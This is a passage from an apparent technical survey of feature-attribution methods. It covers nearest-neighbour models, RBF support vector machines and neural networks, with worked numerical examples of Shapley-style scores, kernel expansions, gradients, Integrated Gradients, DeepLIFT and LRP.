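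Unlike Shapley values, a list of neighbours does not depend on the choice of a value function. Anyone given the k examples and their labels can repeat the vote and get the model's output. Neighbours also allow checks that feature scores do not. A doctor can look up the records of the five earlier patients behind a prediction, and may find that one of them was misdiagnosed or that the resemblance is superficial. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, recommend looking at the neighbours of misclassified cases to check whether the distance function is a poor choice. They consider this kind of evidence vital in healthcare, where a costly decision needs strong justification. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) proposes a neural network designed to offer the same kind of explanation.

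The argument depends on the neighbours actually producing the prediction. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tried using neighbours to explain ordinary neural networks, measuring similarity in the network's last layer. They removed a test image's nearest neighbours from the training set, retrained the network and checked whether its prediction changed. The prediction changed in at most 1% of cases for handwritten digits and in 19% to 23% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But for CIFAR-10, removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one, which suggests that much of the change came from retraining itself. Predictions depend much more directly on the neighbours in a real nearest-neighbour model. In our two-example model, removing the positive example reverses the prediction.

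Barceló and colleagues call the usual description of nearest neighbours as "self-interpretable" overly simplistic, because a neighbour with hundreds or thousands of features may itself need explaining. The chronic-stress model has only 64 variables, but showing the ten nearest practice assistants would still mean showing 640 survey answers, without indicating which variables mattered.

A second difficulty arises even with two features. In the worked example, the model's only neighbour is the positive example at (1, 2). A reader shown this neighbour would learn that x matches it more closely on feature 1 than on feature 2, but not that feature 1 decided the vote by a wide margin. That depends on the negative example at (3, 1), which the explanation would leave out because it is not a neighbour.

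Barceló and colleagues illustrate what a feature-based explanation can add with a k = 1 model that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. It classifies one image correctly as a 4, and the nearest training image is also a 4, which is reassuring but not very informative. Changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels is enough to turn the prediction into a 9, and those pixels show where the model distinguishes the two digits. (Such minimal changes, and sets of features that are enough to guarantee a prediction, are different from scores and can be hard to compute.)

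Barredo Arrieta and colleagues narrow the disagreement by acknowledging that a very large k, many variables or a complicated distance can make the model too complex for a person to follow. For a handful of meaningful features, showing the neighbours is probably the better explanation. But the neighbours only show which cases led to the prediction, so they don't help someone who has to fill in a table of feature rankings.

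### Scoring features by average distance

*Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score features for nearest-neighbour models. The method uses the few examples of the predicted class nearest to x and the same number from the other class. Each feature's score is the average distance on that feature from x to the other-class examples, minus the average distance to the predicted-class examples. A feature therefore gets a high score if x is close to the predicted class on that feature and far from the other. The method then rescales the scores so that their squares sum to 1.

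In the worked example, with one example from each class and squared distances, the method gives 8 and −3 before rescaling and about 0.94 and −0.35 after. These values match the exact split because, with one example per class, the method makes the same comparison as the vote.

The definition leaves open whether "distance" along a single feature means the absolute or the squared difference. In the original example, absolute differences give scores of 2 and −1, which have the right signs. After feature 2 doubles in scale, they give −2 and 2 for the negative prediction. These scores sum to zero, as if the vote had been a tie, although the squared distances were 17 and 13. Squared differences give −8 and 12, which add up to the margin of 4.

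Averaging causes another problem when the method uses several examples per class. Suppose k = 3, the three nearest positive examples are at squared distances 1, 2 and 10, and the three nearest negative ones are at 3, 4 and 5. The three nearest overall are two positives and a negative, so the vote is positive. But the positive examples are farther away on average, 4.33 against 4. The feature scores therefore add up to a negative number before rescaling, which would suggest that the features as a whole opposed the prediction. The scores fit a classifier that compares average distances rather than one that counts votes. *Learning Local Metrics and Influential Regions for Classification* (2018) uses a similar classifier as an alternative to the vote, but with plain distances instead of squared ones.

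The final rescaling also removes the size of the margin. Scores of 8 and −3 give the same result as scores of 0.08 and −0.03, so a reader can't tell a clear win from a near tie.

Vascotto and colleagues tested how stable the scores were on five datasets. They made slightly altered copies of each test case, kept the copies that received the same prediction, and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. Average agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.83 across the datasets for the nearest-neighbour scores. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 for a neural network's scores, which came from a different method. Vascotto and colleagues conclude that their nearest-neighbour method shows "too large a variability" and needs replacing.

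Some of this variability may be correct, though, because a small change to the input can bring in a different neighbour. The coefficients of the comparison then change, and an accurate score has to change with them. A stability test can't separate this from noise that the method adds. Vascotto and colleagues also checked whether stable scores went with cases where a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network all made the same prediction. On three of the five datasets, the nearest-neighbour scores did about as well as guessing or slightly worse. But this test is weak evidence about whether the scores are right, since three models can agree on a prediction for different reasons.

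### KNN-Shapley scores examples, not features

KNN-Shapley, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the Shapley formula to nearest-neighbour models, but it scores training examples rather than features. Its value function v(S) is the number of correct labels among the k nearest examples in S, divided by k, where S is now a set of training examples. An example's score is therefore its average effect on getting a particular test case right. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, list the main uses of such scores as finding mislabelled data and dividing revenue among the people who supplied the data.

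The computation is remarkably cheap. Number the N training examples from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if not. The farthest example scores c_N / N. Working inwards from there,

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i

Suppose the true label in the worked example is positive. The negative example is farther away and scores 0/2 = 0, and the positive one scores 0 + 1 = 1. After feature 2 doubles in scale, the positive example becomes the farther one and scores ½, while the negative one scores ½ − 1 = −½, meaning that it makes this prediction worse. The scores now add up to 0 because the model gets the case wrong.

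After the examples are sorted by distance, a single pass through them gives every score, and Jia and colleagues ran the method on datasets of up to 10 million examples. The method is this fast because its formula, like the vote, uses only the labels and the order of the distances. The features themselves don't appear in the formula, so two datasets with entirely different measurements would get the same scores if their examples had the same labels and came in the same order of distance.

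## Why can the coefficients of an RBF support vector machine not be traced back to the inputs?

An RBF support vector machine also compares a new case with stored examples. *Distance Metric Learning for Kernel Machines* (2012) describes it as a "soft" nearest-neighbour rule, in which every support vector votes and closer ones count for more. Unlike a nearest-neighbour model, the machine has coefficients fitted using the labels. But each coefficient applies to a stored example rather than a feature, so the coefficients do not provide a ranking of the features.

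### One coefficient per support vector

Let Φ(x) be the input x after the transformation that the kernel implies. In the transformed space the machine is an ordinary linear classifier, f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b, which predicts the positive class when f(x) is above zero. Training looks for the shortest weight vector w that gives yᵢ f(uᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example uᵢ, where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. (In practice it tolerates some violations, at a price that the analyst sets.)

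The best w is always a weighted sum of the transformed training examples. To see why, split any candidate into a part that is such a sum and a part perpendicular to all the examples. The perpendicular part has no effect on f at any training example, but it makes w longer, so the shortest solution has none. That leaves w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ Φ(uᵢ), with no αᵢ below zero. Since the kernel k is the inner product of two transformed inputs,

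f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, uᵢ) + b

Examples that satisfy their constraint with strict inequality get αᵢ = 0 and drop out, leaving only the support vectors. Fitting the intercept b also requires the products αᵢyᵢ to sum to zero.

With a linear kernel, k(x, u) = x·u, we can combine the support vectors into one weight per feature, wⱼ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ uᵢⱼ, without knowing x and however many support vectors there are. The two stored examples from the nearest-neighbour case, a positive one at (1, 2) and a negative one at (3, 1), both have α = 0.4. The weights are therefore 0.4 × (1 − 3) = −0.8 and 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 0.4, and f(x) = 1 − 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂. This is one fifth of the nearest-neighbour comparison, 5 − 4x₁ + 2x₂, so the two models have the same decision boundary.

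### A kernel with six coordinates

Other kernels don't collapse this way, but some still allow a full accounting. With two features, the kernel (1 + x·z)² multiplies out to

1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂

This is the inner product of two lists of six coordinates. For x the list is 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂. Three of the six contain x₁, so the machine has three weights that involve feature 1. For the same two training examples, the trained machine is

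f(x) = 1 + (2/85)(−4x₁ + 2x₂ − 8x₁² + 3x₂² − 2x₁x₂)

Two terms contain only feature 1, and a third, −2x₁x₂, contains both feature 1 and feature 2. Giving feature 1 a single score requires deciding how to treat the shared term, as with the pair terms of a GA²M, but every term is visible in the formula.

The list of coordinates gets long. *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel* (Cotter, Keshet and Srebro, 2011) gives the number of distinct products of up to r features out of d, repeats allowed, as (d + r)! / (d! r!). For the 64 variables of the chronic-stress study, the squared kernel would have 2,145 coordinates, and 65 of them would contain any given variable. The cubed kernel would have 47,905 coordinates.

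### The RBF kernel's coordinates

Cotter and colleagues write out the same kind of list for the RBF kernel. The squared distance between x and z is ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² − 2x·z, so the kernel splits into three factors:

exp(−γ‖x − z‖²) = exp(−γ‖x‖²) × exp(−γ‖z‖²) × exp(2γ x·z)

The last factor expands by the series exp(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + …, which never ends, and each power of x·z breaks up into products of features just as the square did. With two features, this gives one coordinate for every pair of whole numbers a and b from zero upwards:

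exp(−γ(x₁² + x₂²)) × √((2γ)ᵃ⁺ᵇ / (a! b!)) × x₁ᵃ x₂ᵇ

The factor in front is a larger problem than the infinite length, because it contains every feature. Even the coordinate with a = 1 and b = 0, which looks as if it belongs to feature 1, also depends on feature 2. With γ = 0.5 it is x₁ exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), and at x₁ = 1 it equals 0.61 if x₂ is 0 but only 0.08 if x₂ is 2. The infinite length is less of a problem because high powers matter less and less when γ is moderate. Cotter and colleagues train usable machines on a list that they cut off at a low degree.

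Changing coordinates would not separate the features either. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) cites a theorem that the functions an RBF kernel can build include no non-zero polynomial, not even a constant, which rules out a term such as 2x₁. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) credits the result about constants to a 2008 book by Steinwart and Christmann and extends it to many other kernels that depend only on x − z.

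The output of a trained RBF machine depends on every feature, at least slightly, so it cannot be a function of one feature alone. Each term αᵢyᵢk(x, uᵢ) approaches zero as x₂ grows without limit, so their sum does too. If the sum did not depend on x₂, it would therefore be zero for every input, which is not true of a trained machine. The same argument applies to every other feature.

This has an odd consequence for a column that never varies. Suppose that feature j equals c for every training case. A linear machine gives it the weight c × Σ αᵢyᵢ, which is zero. In an RBF machine, the same column multiplies the whole sum by exp(−γ(xⱼ − c)²). With γ = 0.2, a new case that differs from c by 3 has its evidence cut to about a sixth, on the strength of a feature from which training could learn nothing. (The RBF kernel is a product of one such factor per feature. Some methods exploit this to compute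 Shapley values, and others train a separate γ for each feature.)

These results apply only to exact terms. On a bounded region, a weighted sum of RBF kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including a straight line or a function that ignores x₂. A machine with a very small γ is nearly linear. If γ times the squared distance is small for all the cases involved, then k(x, u) is close to 1 − γ‖x − u‖². Substituting this into the sum leaves a constant plus a weight of 2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ uᵢⱼ on feature j, as in the linear formula, because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero and the 1 and ‖x‖² terms therefore cancel.

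But people usually choose an RBF kernel because they expect a curved boundary, and then γ is not that small. A curved boundary improves accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. In benchmarks by Cotter and colleagues, a linear machine misclassified 15.0% of cases in the Adult dataset and an RBF machine 14.9%, so an analyst could switch to the linear one and read its weights with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Cov1 dataset, however, the linear machine misclassified 22.7% and the RBF machine 6.2%.

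### The pre-image problem

With a linear kernel, w is in the same space as the inputs, so if the inputs are images, we can print w as an image. With any other kernel, w is a point in the transformed space, and to print it we would need to find an input x such that Φ(x) = w. This is called the pre-image problem. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes that an exact pre-image typically does not exist, so we can only approximate one.

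With the six-coordinate kernel, for example, the transformed inputs form a two-dimensional surface in a six-dimensional space, and most points in that space lie off the surface. The vector w is one of them, because its first coordinate is Σ αᵢyᵢ, which is 0, while the first coordinate of every transformed input is 1.

For the RBF kernel, we can picture Φ(u) as an upward bump centred on u. The weight vector w is then a sum of upward bumps on the positive support vectors and downward bumps on the negative ones. A pre-image of w would be an input whose bump equals that sum, but bumps with different centres never add up to a single bump. So if an RBF machine has learned from both classes, its w has no exact pre-image.

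Researchers have long studied approximate pre-images, mostly to clean up noisy images. N'konzi and Klus (2026) review this work in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*. Early methods search for the input whose transformed version is nearest to the target, and the result depends on where the search starts. The scikit-learn library instead fits a regression from transformed points back to inputs. N'konzi and Klus propose a simple rule that maps each transformed training example back to the original, and a sum of transformed examples to the corresponding sum of the original examples. On clean images of handwritten digits, the regression method had up to 43.6% lower error than their rule, but this advantage disappeared on heavily noisy images. On data from two nested circles, the regression method moved some points to the wrong circle.

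Applying their rule to w gives Σ αᵢ yᵢ uᵢ. This is the linear formula with coefficients from an RBF machine, and it is easy to compute with any software that stores the support vectors. But it can fail completely as a list of feature scores. In the exclusive-or problem, the positive examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the negative ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). All four get the same α by symmetry, so the positive and negative sums are both α × (1, 1) and cancel. Both features score zero, although both are needed to classify the four examples correctly.

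### The gradient and its peaks

What the analyst loses, then, is a finite list of coefficients that each belong to a single feature. The function itself remains fully explicit. Anyone who has the support vectors, their coefficients, γ and b can compute f at any input, and can also differentiate it. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, give the slope for a function of this form. In the notation used here it is

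∂f/∂xⱼ = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (uᵢⱼ − xⱼ) k(x, uᵢ)

At an input x, each positive support vector contributes a slope towards itself and each negative one contributes a slope away from itself, weighted by its similarity to x. Adding these slopes gives one number per feature for that input and takes about as much computation as one prediction.

The numbers can mislead, as the two stored examples show. With γ = 0.2, an RBF machine trained on them has α ≈ 1.58 for both and b = 0. Its boundary is the line of points equally far from the two examples, the same line as before, on which feature 1 counts twice as much as feature 2 and in the opposite direction. The slopes agree with this at the boundary and depart from it elsewhere:

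| Input | f | Slope for feature 1 | Slope for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5), on the boundary | 0 | −0.99 | 0.49 |
| (0, 0) | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| (0.46, 2.27), the peak of f | 1.16 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 3), beyond the peak | 0.55 | 0.42 | −0.21 |

At (0, 0), the boundary is half as far away along feature 1 as along feature 2, even though the slopes make feature 1 seem almost irrelevant. Both slopes are zero at the peak, where the output is highest, close to the positive support vector. Beyond the peak, their signs reverse. At (−1, 3), the slope for feature 1 is positive, so raising feature 1 seems to strengthen the case for the positive class, although it moves the input towards the negative class.

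The slopes describe f correctly, but f adds up similarities, so it peaks near support vectors and falls back towards b far from all of them, even deep inside one class's region. Bley and colleagues plot a two-dimensional example in which the gradient often fails to point towards the boundary for this reason. They rewrite the machine as a network that keeps the boundary and removes the peaks. Baehrens and colleagues describe the gradient reversing direction in the same way for a machine with one feature and two clusters of data.

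Baehrens and colleagues avoid the problem by differentiating an estimated probability instead of f. They label the data with the classifier's own predictions, and estimate the probability of a class at x as that class's share of the total similarity to x. In the two-example case with γ = 0.2, the share of the positive class is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2(5 − 4x₁ + 2x₂)))

This is a logistic regression, and its slopes are in the ratio −2 to 1 everywhere. With more data, the estimate only approximates the classifier. It is fitted to agree with the classifier as often as possible, and its slopes can be wrong where the two disagree.

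Even good local slopes do not always combine into one score per feature. Baehrens and colleagues applied their method to a nearest-neighbour model that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. The model put the latter two in the same class, but the explanation for *setosa* was that its petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, while for *virginica* it was that they are larger.

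### Choosing a kernel with readable coordinates

An analyst who wants coefficients could choose a kernel that has them. Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, do this with a method they call ORCA. They start from a short list of polynomials in one feature, p₀ to pₙ, where p₀ is a constant. A coordinate is a product of one polynomial per feature, so d features give (n + 1)ᵈ coordinates. Because p₀ is a constant, the product p₂(x₁)p₀(x₂) depends on x₁ alone. An RBF machine cannot have such a term. The weight on each coordinate p is Σ αᵢ yᵢ p(uᵢ), and together these weights reproduce the machine exactly.

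ORCA squares the weights and reports each group of terms' share of the total. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues demonstrate it on four machines with two features each, using test sets constructed so that every machine scores exactly 90%. In one machine, 99.6% of the total is in single-feature terms, while in another, 99.8% is in terms that combine both features, a difference that accuracy could not have revealed. A third machine was trained on labels that followed a purely additive rule but still had 18.6% in combined terms, so the shares describe the trained machine and not the process that generated the data.

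Their example with real data uses six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine from 310 patients, some with spinal disorders. The best polynomial support vector machine had 729 coordinates and classified 83.5% of test patients correctly, against 68% for always guessing the larger class. Single-feature terms held only 6% of the squared weight, while terms with three or more features held 80%. The degree to which a vertebra has slipped forward appeared in terms with 90% of the squared weight, and each of the other five measurements appeared in terms with between 46% and 61%.

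These percentages add up to far more than 100%, since a term with four features counts towards all four. They also have no sign and do not refer to any particular patient. To explain one prediction, the analyst would still have to divide each term among its features. Terms with three or more features carry 80% of the weight, so the convention for dividing them would determine most of the result.

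The squared weights add up to the variance of the output when inputs are drawn from the distribution that defines the polynomials, in which every feature is independent of the others. The spinal measurements are far from independent, since pelvic incidence is geometrically the sum of pelvic tilt and sacral slope. The shares of this variance therefore describe how the machine behaves on inputs that include many spines that could not exist, much like scores under the interventional rule.

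The share in single-feature terms also depends on the choice of polynomials. On a two-feature problem with interleaved spirals, it ranged from 13% to 30% across five versions of the kernel, all of which classified 97% to 99% of test points correctly. None of this applies to an RBF machine that is already trained. The analyst has to train a different machine and explain that one, as Bizzotto and colleagues did with their linear kernels, although a polynomial machine, unlike a linear one, can represent interactions.

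### Rewriting the predictions as a linear model

Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, keep the RBF kernel and show that a weighted sum of the original features can exactly reproduce the kernel model's predictions when there are at least as many features as observations. They argue that one can interpret the weights as in ordinary regression, and that the result covers support vector machines as well as other kernel methods.

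The algebra is right, but we learn little about the kernel model from it. Let X be the table of training data, with n rows and p columns, and let η be the list of the model's n outputs on those rows. Coefficients g that satisfy Xg = η must solve n equations in p unknowns. If p is at least n and no row is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for every possible η. We could replace the model's outputs with random numbers and still find coefficients that match them exactly. In this case, the kernel matrix and its inverse cancel in Groenen and Greenacre's formula, leaving the smallest g that reproduces η. The kernel therefore affects the coefficients only through the model's outputs on the training rows.

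The two-example RBF machine has two features and two training cases, with outputs of 1 and −1. Without an intercept, the rewritten model is −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. With an intercept that is exempt from the penalty on size, it is 1 − 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, which is also the linear machine from earlier. Both match the RBF machine exactly on the training cases, but they rank the importance of the two features in opposite order. At the new input (−1, 3), both give 3, while the RBF machine gives 0.55.

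Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that the kernel model's predictions for new cases are not a linear combination of the features, so they offer Xg as an approximation and test it. In one test, they predicted the sugar content of apples from 255 spectral measurements, after cutting the dataset from 642 apples to 179 so that features would outnumber cases. The kernel model and the linear version necessarily had identical errors on the training apples. On new apples, the kernel model was more accurate in about 62 of 100 random splits, so the linear version lost fairly little accuracy here. This is evidence that a linear model suits these data, and an analyst could have fitted one directly.

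The other test used 975 people, some with Crohn's disease, and the abundance of 48 groups of gut bacteria. With more people than features, the rewriting is approximate even on the training data. The median error rates over 100 splits were:

| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Rewritten as linear | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

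The RBF model had the lowest test error in every split. Its error was 4.3 percentage points lower than logistic regression's, while the rewritten version's was only 0.6 points lower. Groenen and Greenacre observe that the rewritten version's coefficients look like a shrunken version of the logistic regression's. These coefficients may well be a steadier guide to which bacteria are associated with the disease, since they varied less from split to split. But they cannot explain why the RBF model correctly classifies some patients that a linear model misclassifies.

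## Why do a neural network's weights not say which inputs matter, and what do gradient methods add?

The coefficients of an RBF machine belong to training examples, but each unit in a neural network's first layer has one weight per feature. Bozorgmehr and colleagues used a network's weights to rank predictors of chronic stress, and researchers have proposed formulas for such rankings since at least 1991. However, the effect of a weight depends on the rest of the network and on the input.

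A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ g(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from feature i to hidden unit j, vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output, and bⱼ and c are constants. The activation function g makes the network non-linear. The examples below use ReLU(t), a common choice, which equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise.

The simplest score adds up the sizes of a feature's first-layer weights. Tkachev, Sorokin and colleagues (2020) used this score in *Flexible Data Trimming Improves Performance of Global Machine Learning Methods*, for networks that used gene activity to predict whether cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy. They had 21 datasets with 1,778 patients in total, and treated agreement between the gene rankings of different model types as evidence that the models were not fitting noise.

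This score ignores everything after the first layer. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, point out that a large first-layer weight means little if the weights after it are small. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all the weights into a unit by 100 and divide the weight out of it by 100 without changing any prediction:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) = 0.01 ReLU(100x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

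The first-layer scores are 1 and 1 for the network on the left, and 100 and 1 for the network on the right.

### Following the paths to the output

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, divides each hidden unit's importance among the features in proportion to the sizes of their weights:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| × |wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|

It then rescales the scores to add up to 100%. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses this version. However, according to *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, the original algorithm left out the output weights vⱼ, and a later modification added them. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks*, print a formula with vⱼ in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels. A unit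 with almost no effect on the output then counts as much as any other. Two studies that both report "Garson's algorithm" may therefore have used different formulas.

Including the output weights does not solve the scaling problem. For the right-hand network above, the formula gives x₁ about 1% and x₂ about 99%, the reverse of the ranking by first-layer weights. For the left-hand network, it gives 50% each.

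Olden's method, also known as the connection weight approach, multiplies the weights along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the products, keeping their signs:

Oᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼᵢ

Scaling a unit up and down now cancels, so both features score 1 in both networks. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared this method with several others on simulated data and favoured it. The method is exact if the activation function is linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that such a network has ordinary linear coefficients, which Olden's formula computes.

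With a non-linear activation function, the products can cancel when the effects do not. The network f = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Its two products are 1 and −1, so Olden's method gives x a score of zero even though x is the only input. If we add 0.01 ReLU(x₂) to the network, x₂ becomes the top-ranked feature with a score of 0.01. Garson's algorithm handles this case well, giving x more than 99% of the total importance.

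Scoring importance from the weights fails on f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 100), where x₂ always lies between 0 and 1. The second unit never switches on, so x₂ has no effect on any prediction. But the input and output weights of both units are 1, so Garson's algorithm gives each feature 50% and Olden's gives each a score of 1. Neither formula includes the constant −100 that keeps the second unit off.

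Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes applied both methods to a network that forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory in the Pyrenees. The network had 55 ReLU units and took the levels of the past 12 weeks as inputs. Both methods ranked the most recent week first. This is plausible, because repeating last week's value gave an error of 11.42, not much worse than the network's 10.51. But that comparison supports the ranking without using the weights. Garson's algorithm also appears in medical and social research, such as *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)*, which uses it to score five genes, and *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*.

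### A different linear model in each region

Both examples become simple once we know which units are on. For a given input, a ReLU unit either passes its sum through unchanged or outputs zero. If we delete the units that are off, the remaining network is linear, and feature i has the effective weight

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over active units j of vⱼ wⱼᵢ

This is Olden's formula without the inactive units. In the first example, the effective weight of x is 1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative. In the second, the effective weight of x₂ is zero everywhere in its range. For deeper networks, *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) obtains the same quantity by multiplying the weight matrices of all layers and the slopes of the activation functions at the given input. With ReLU each slope is 0 or 1, and with smoother functions it varies continuously.

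A ReLU network's effective weights change only when an input crosses a boundary where some unit switches on or off. The network therefore divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear model in each. The radon network's 55 units can divide its 12-dimensional input space into up to 595 billion regions, while the whole record contains 383 weekly values. Most of these linear models never produce a prediction that anyone uses, as with the pairs of examples in a nearest-neighbour model, but no single one can be reported for the whole network.

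Pizarroso and colleagues summarise the effective weights over a dataset by their mean, their spread and their average square. The mean has the same weakness as Olden's score, since it is zero for the absolute-value network if positive and negative inputs are equally common. The average square avoids this cancellation, but *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns that a feature with strong effects on a few cases and weak effects on the rest still gets a low score. A drug allergy that matters for one patient in a thousand would be an example.

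Networks can make nearly identical predictions and still have different derivatives. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 1. Pizarroso and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they also expect networks that predict accurately enough to have the same derivatives, however they were trained.

Averaged gradients can still help find relevant features. Song and Li average the squared derivative of the network's prediction error with respect to each feature, remove the lowest-scoring features, retrain and repeat. They simulated data with 784 features, of which 64 had different averages in the two classes. Their procedure kept about 62 of the 64, along with 7 irrelevant ones. But gradients can only reveal relationships that the network has learned. In a harder simulation, the 64 features differed between the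 classes only in how much they varied. The initial network misclassified 49% of test cases, hardly better than guessing, and the procedure kept only 23 of the 64 features.

### Five ways to score one prediction

Local scores avoid averaging over regions, but they run into a problem known as saturation. Consider the network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The network's output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. The output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2.

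For images, maps of the size of the plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, are called saliency maps. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, because a small change in x no longer affects the output. This zero correctly describes small changes, but it would be a strange explanation of why the output is 1 and not 0.

Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) explains it as extending the local linear model back to an input of zero. In the saturated case the score is 2 × 0 = 0, so multiplying does not help. The score also depends on where the feature's scale has its zero. If a model adds 2 for each degree Celsius, temperature scores 40 at 20°C. If we convert the temperature to kelvins and adjust the model's constant to compensate, the prediction stays the same but the score becomes 586.

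Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a reference point x′ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturation example, with x′ = 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always satisfy completeness, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in f. Programs approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at points along the line, 50 by default in Koenen and Wright's package.

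DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference point, but it does not evaluate anything in between. It runs the network on both inputs and gives each hidden unit a multiplier, which under its "rescale" rule is

(change in the unit's output) / (change in the sum that enters the unit)

The multiplier for a linear step is its weight, and the product of the multipliers along each path gives the effect of a feature. In the example, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, and x rises by 2, so the score is (−1) × ½ × (−1) × 2 = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

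Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output f(x) as the total relevance and passes it backwards. Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ and receives the sum zⱼ, of which input i supplied xᵢwᵢⱼ. Under the simplest rule, input i gets

(xᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

and adds up what it gets from all units. The constants in zⱼ absorb their own share, which then disappears from the scores. In the saturation example the hidden unit outputs 0 at x = 2, so it receives nothing, and the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance. The score of x is 0. As Koenen and Wright note, this simple rule is equivalent to gradient × input in any ReLU network.

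If a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, which sum to 0.01, LRP's simple rule passes back 500 and −499 times the unit's relevance. Among LRP's several other rules, the ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to limit such ratios but loses some relevance, and the αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately.

The methods differ more visibly with two features. For example, f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) outputs 2 at the input (4, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). The network ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) has an extra unit but computes the same function as long as x₂ is not negative.

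| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, or simple LRP | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, first network | 2.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, second network | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, fixed reference | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs, because it works through their hidden units one at a time. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance, which requires such networks to get the same scores, among the standard axioms for attribution methods. Integrated Gradients has this property because it uses only the function's slopes. It still differs from the Shapley value, even with the same reference point, because it moves all the features together from their reference values to their actual values, while the Shapley value switches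 them one at a time.

All the methods agree on the signs in this example, but agreement is often much weaker in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The choice of reference point

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT solve the saturation problem only if the reference point lies outside the flat part of the function. At x = 2, both methods give x a score of 1 when the reference is 0. The score is 0 when the reference is 1, because the output is already 1 there. It is 2 when the reference is −1. Each score is correct for its own reference, since it equals the change in output between that reference and x = 2.

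A poor reference can reverse a score's sign. Koenen and Wright trained a network to predict daily bicycle rentals from the weather and the type of day. It predicted 2,994 rentals for a day at 8.18°C. They explained this prediction with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many reference cases, here a sample of real days. The temperature was well below the average of 15.28°C and was an influential reason for the low prediction.

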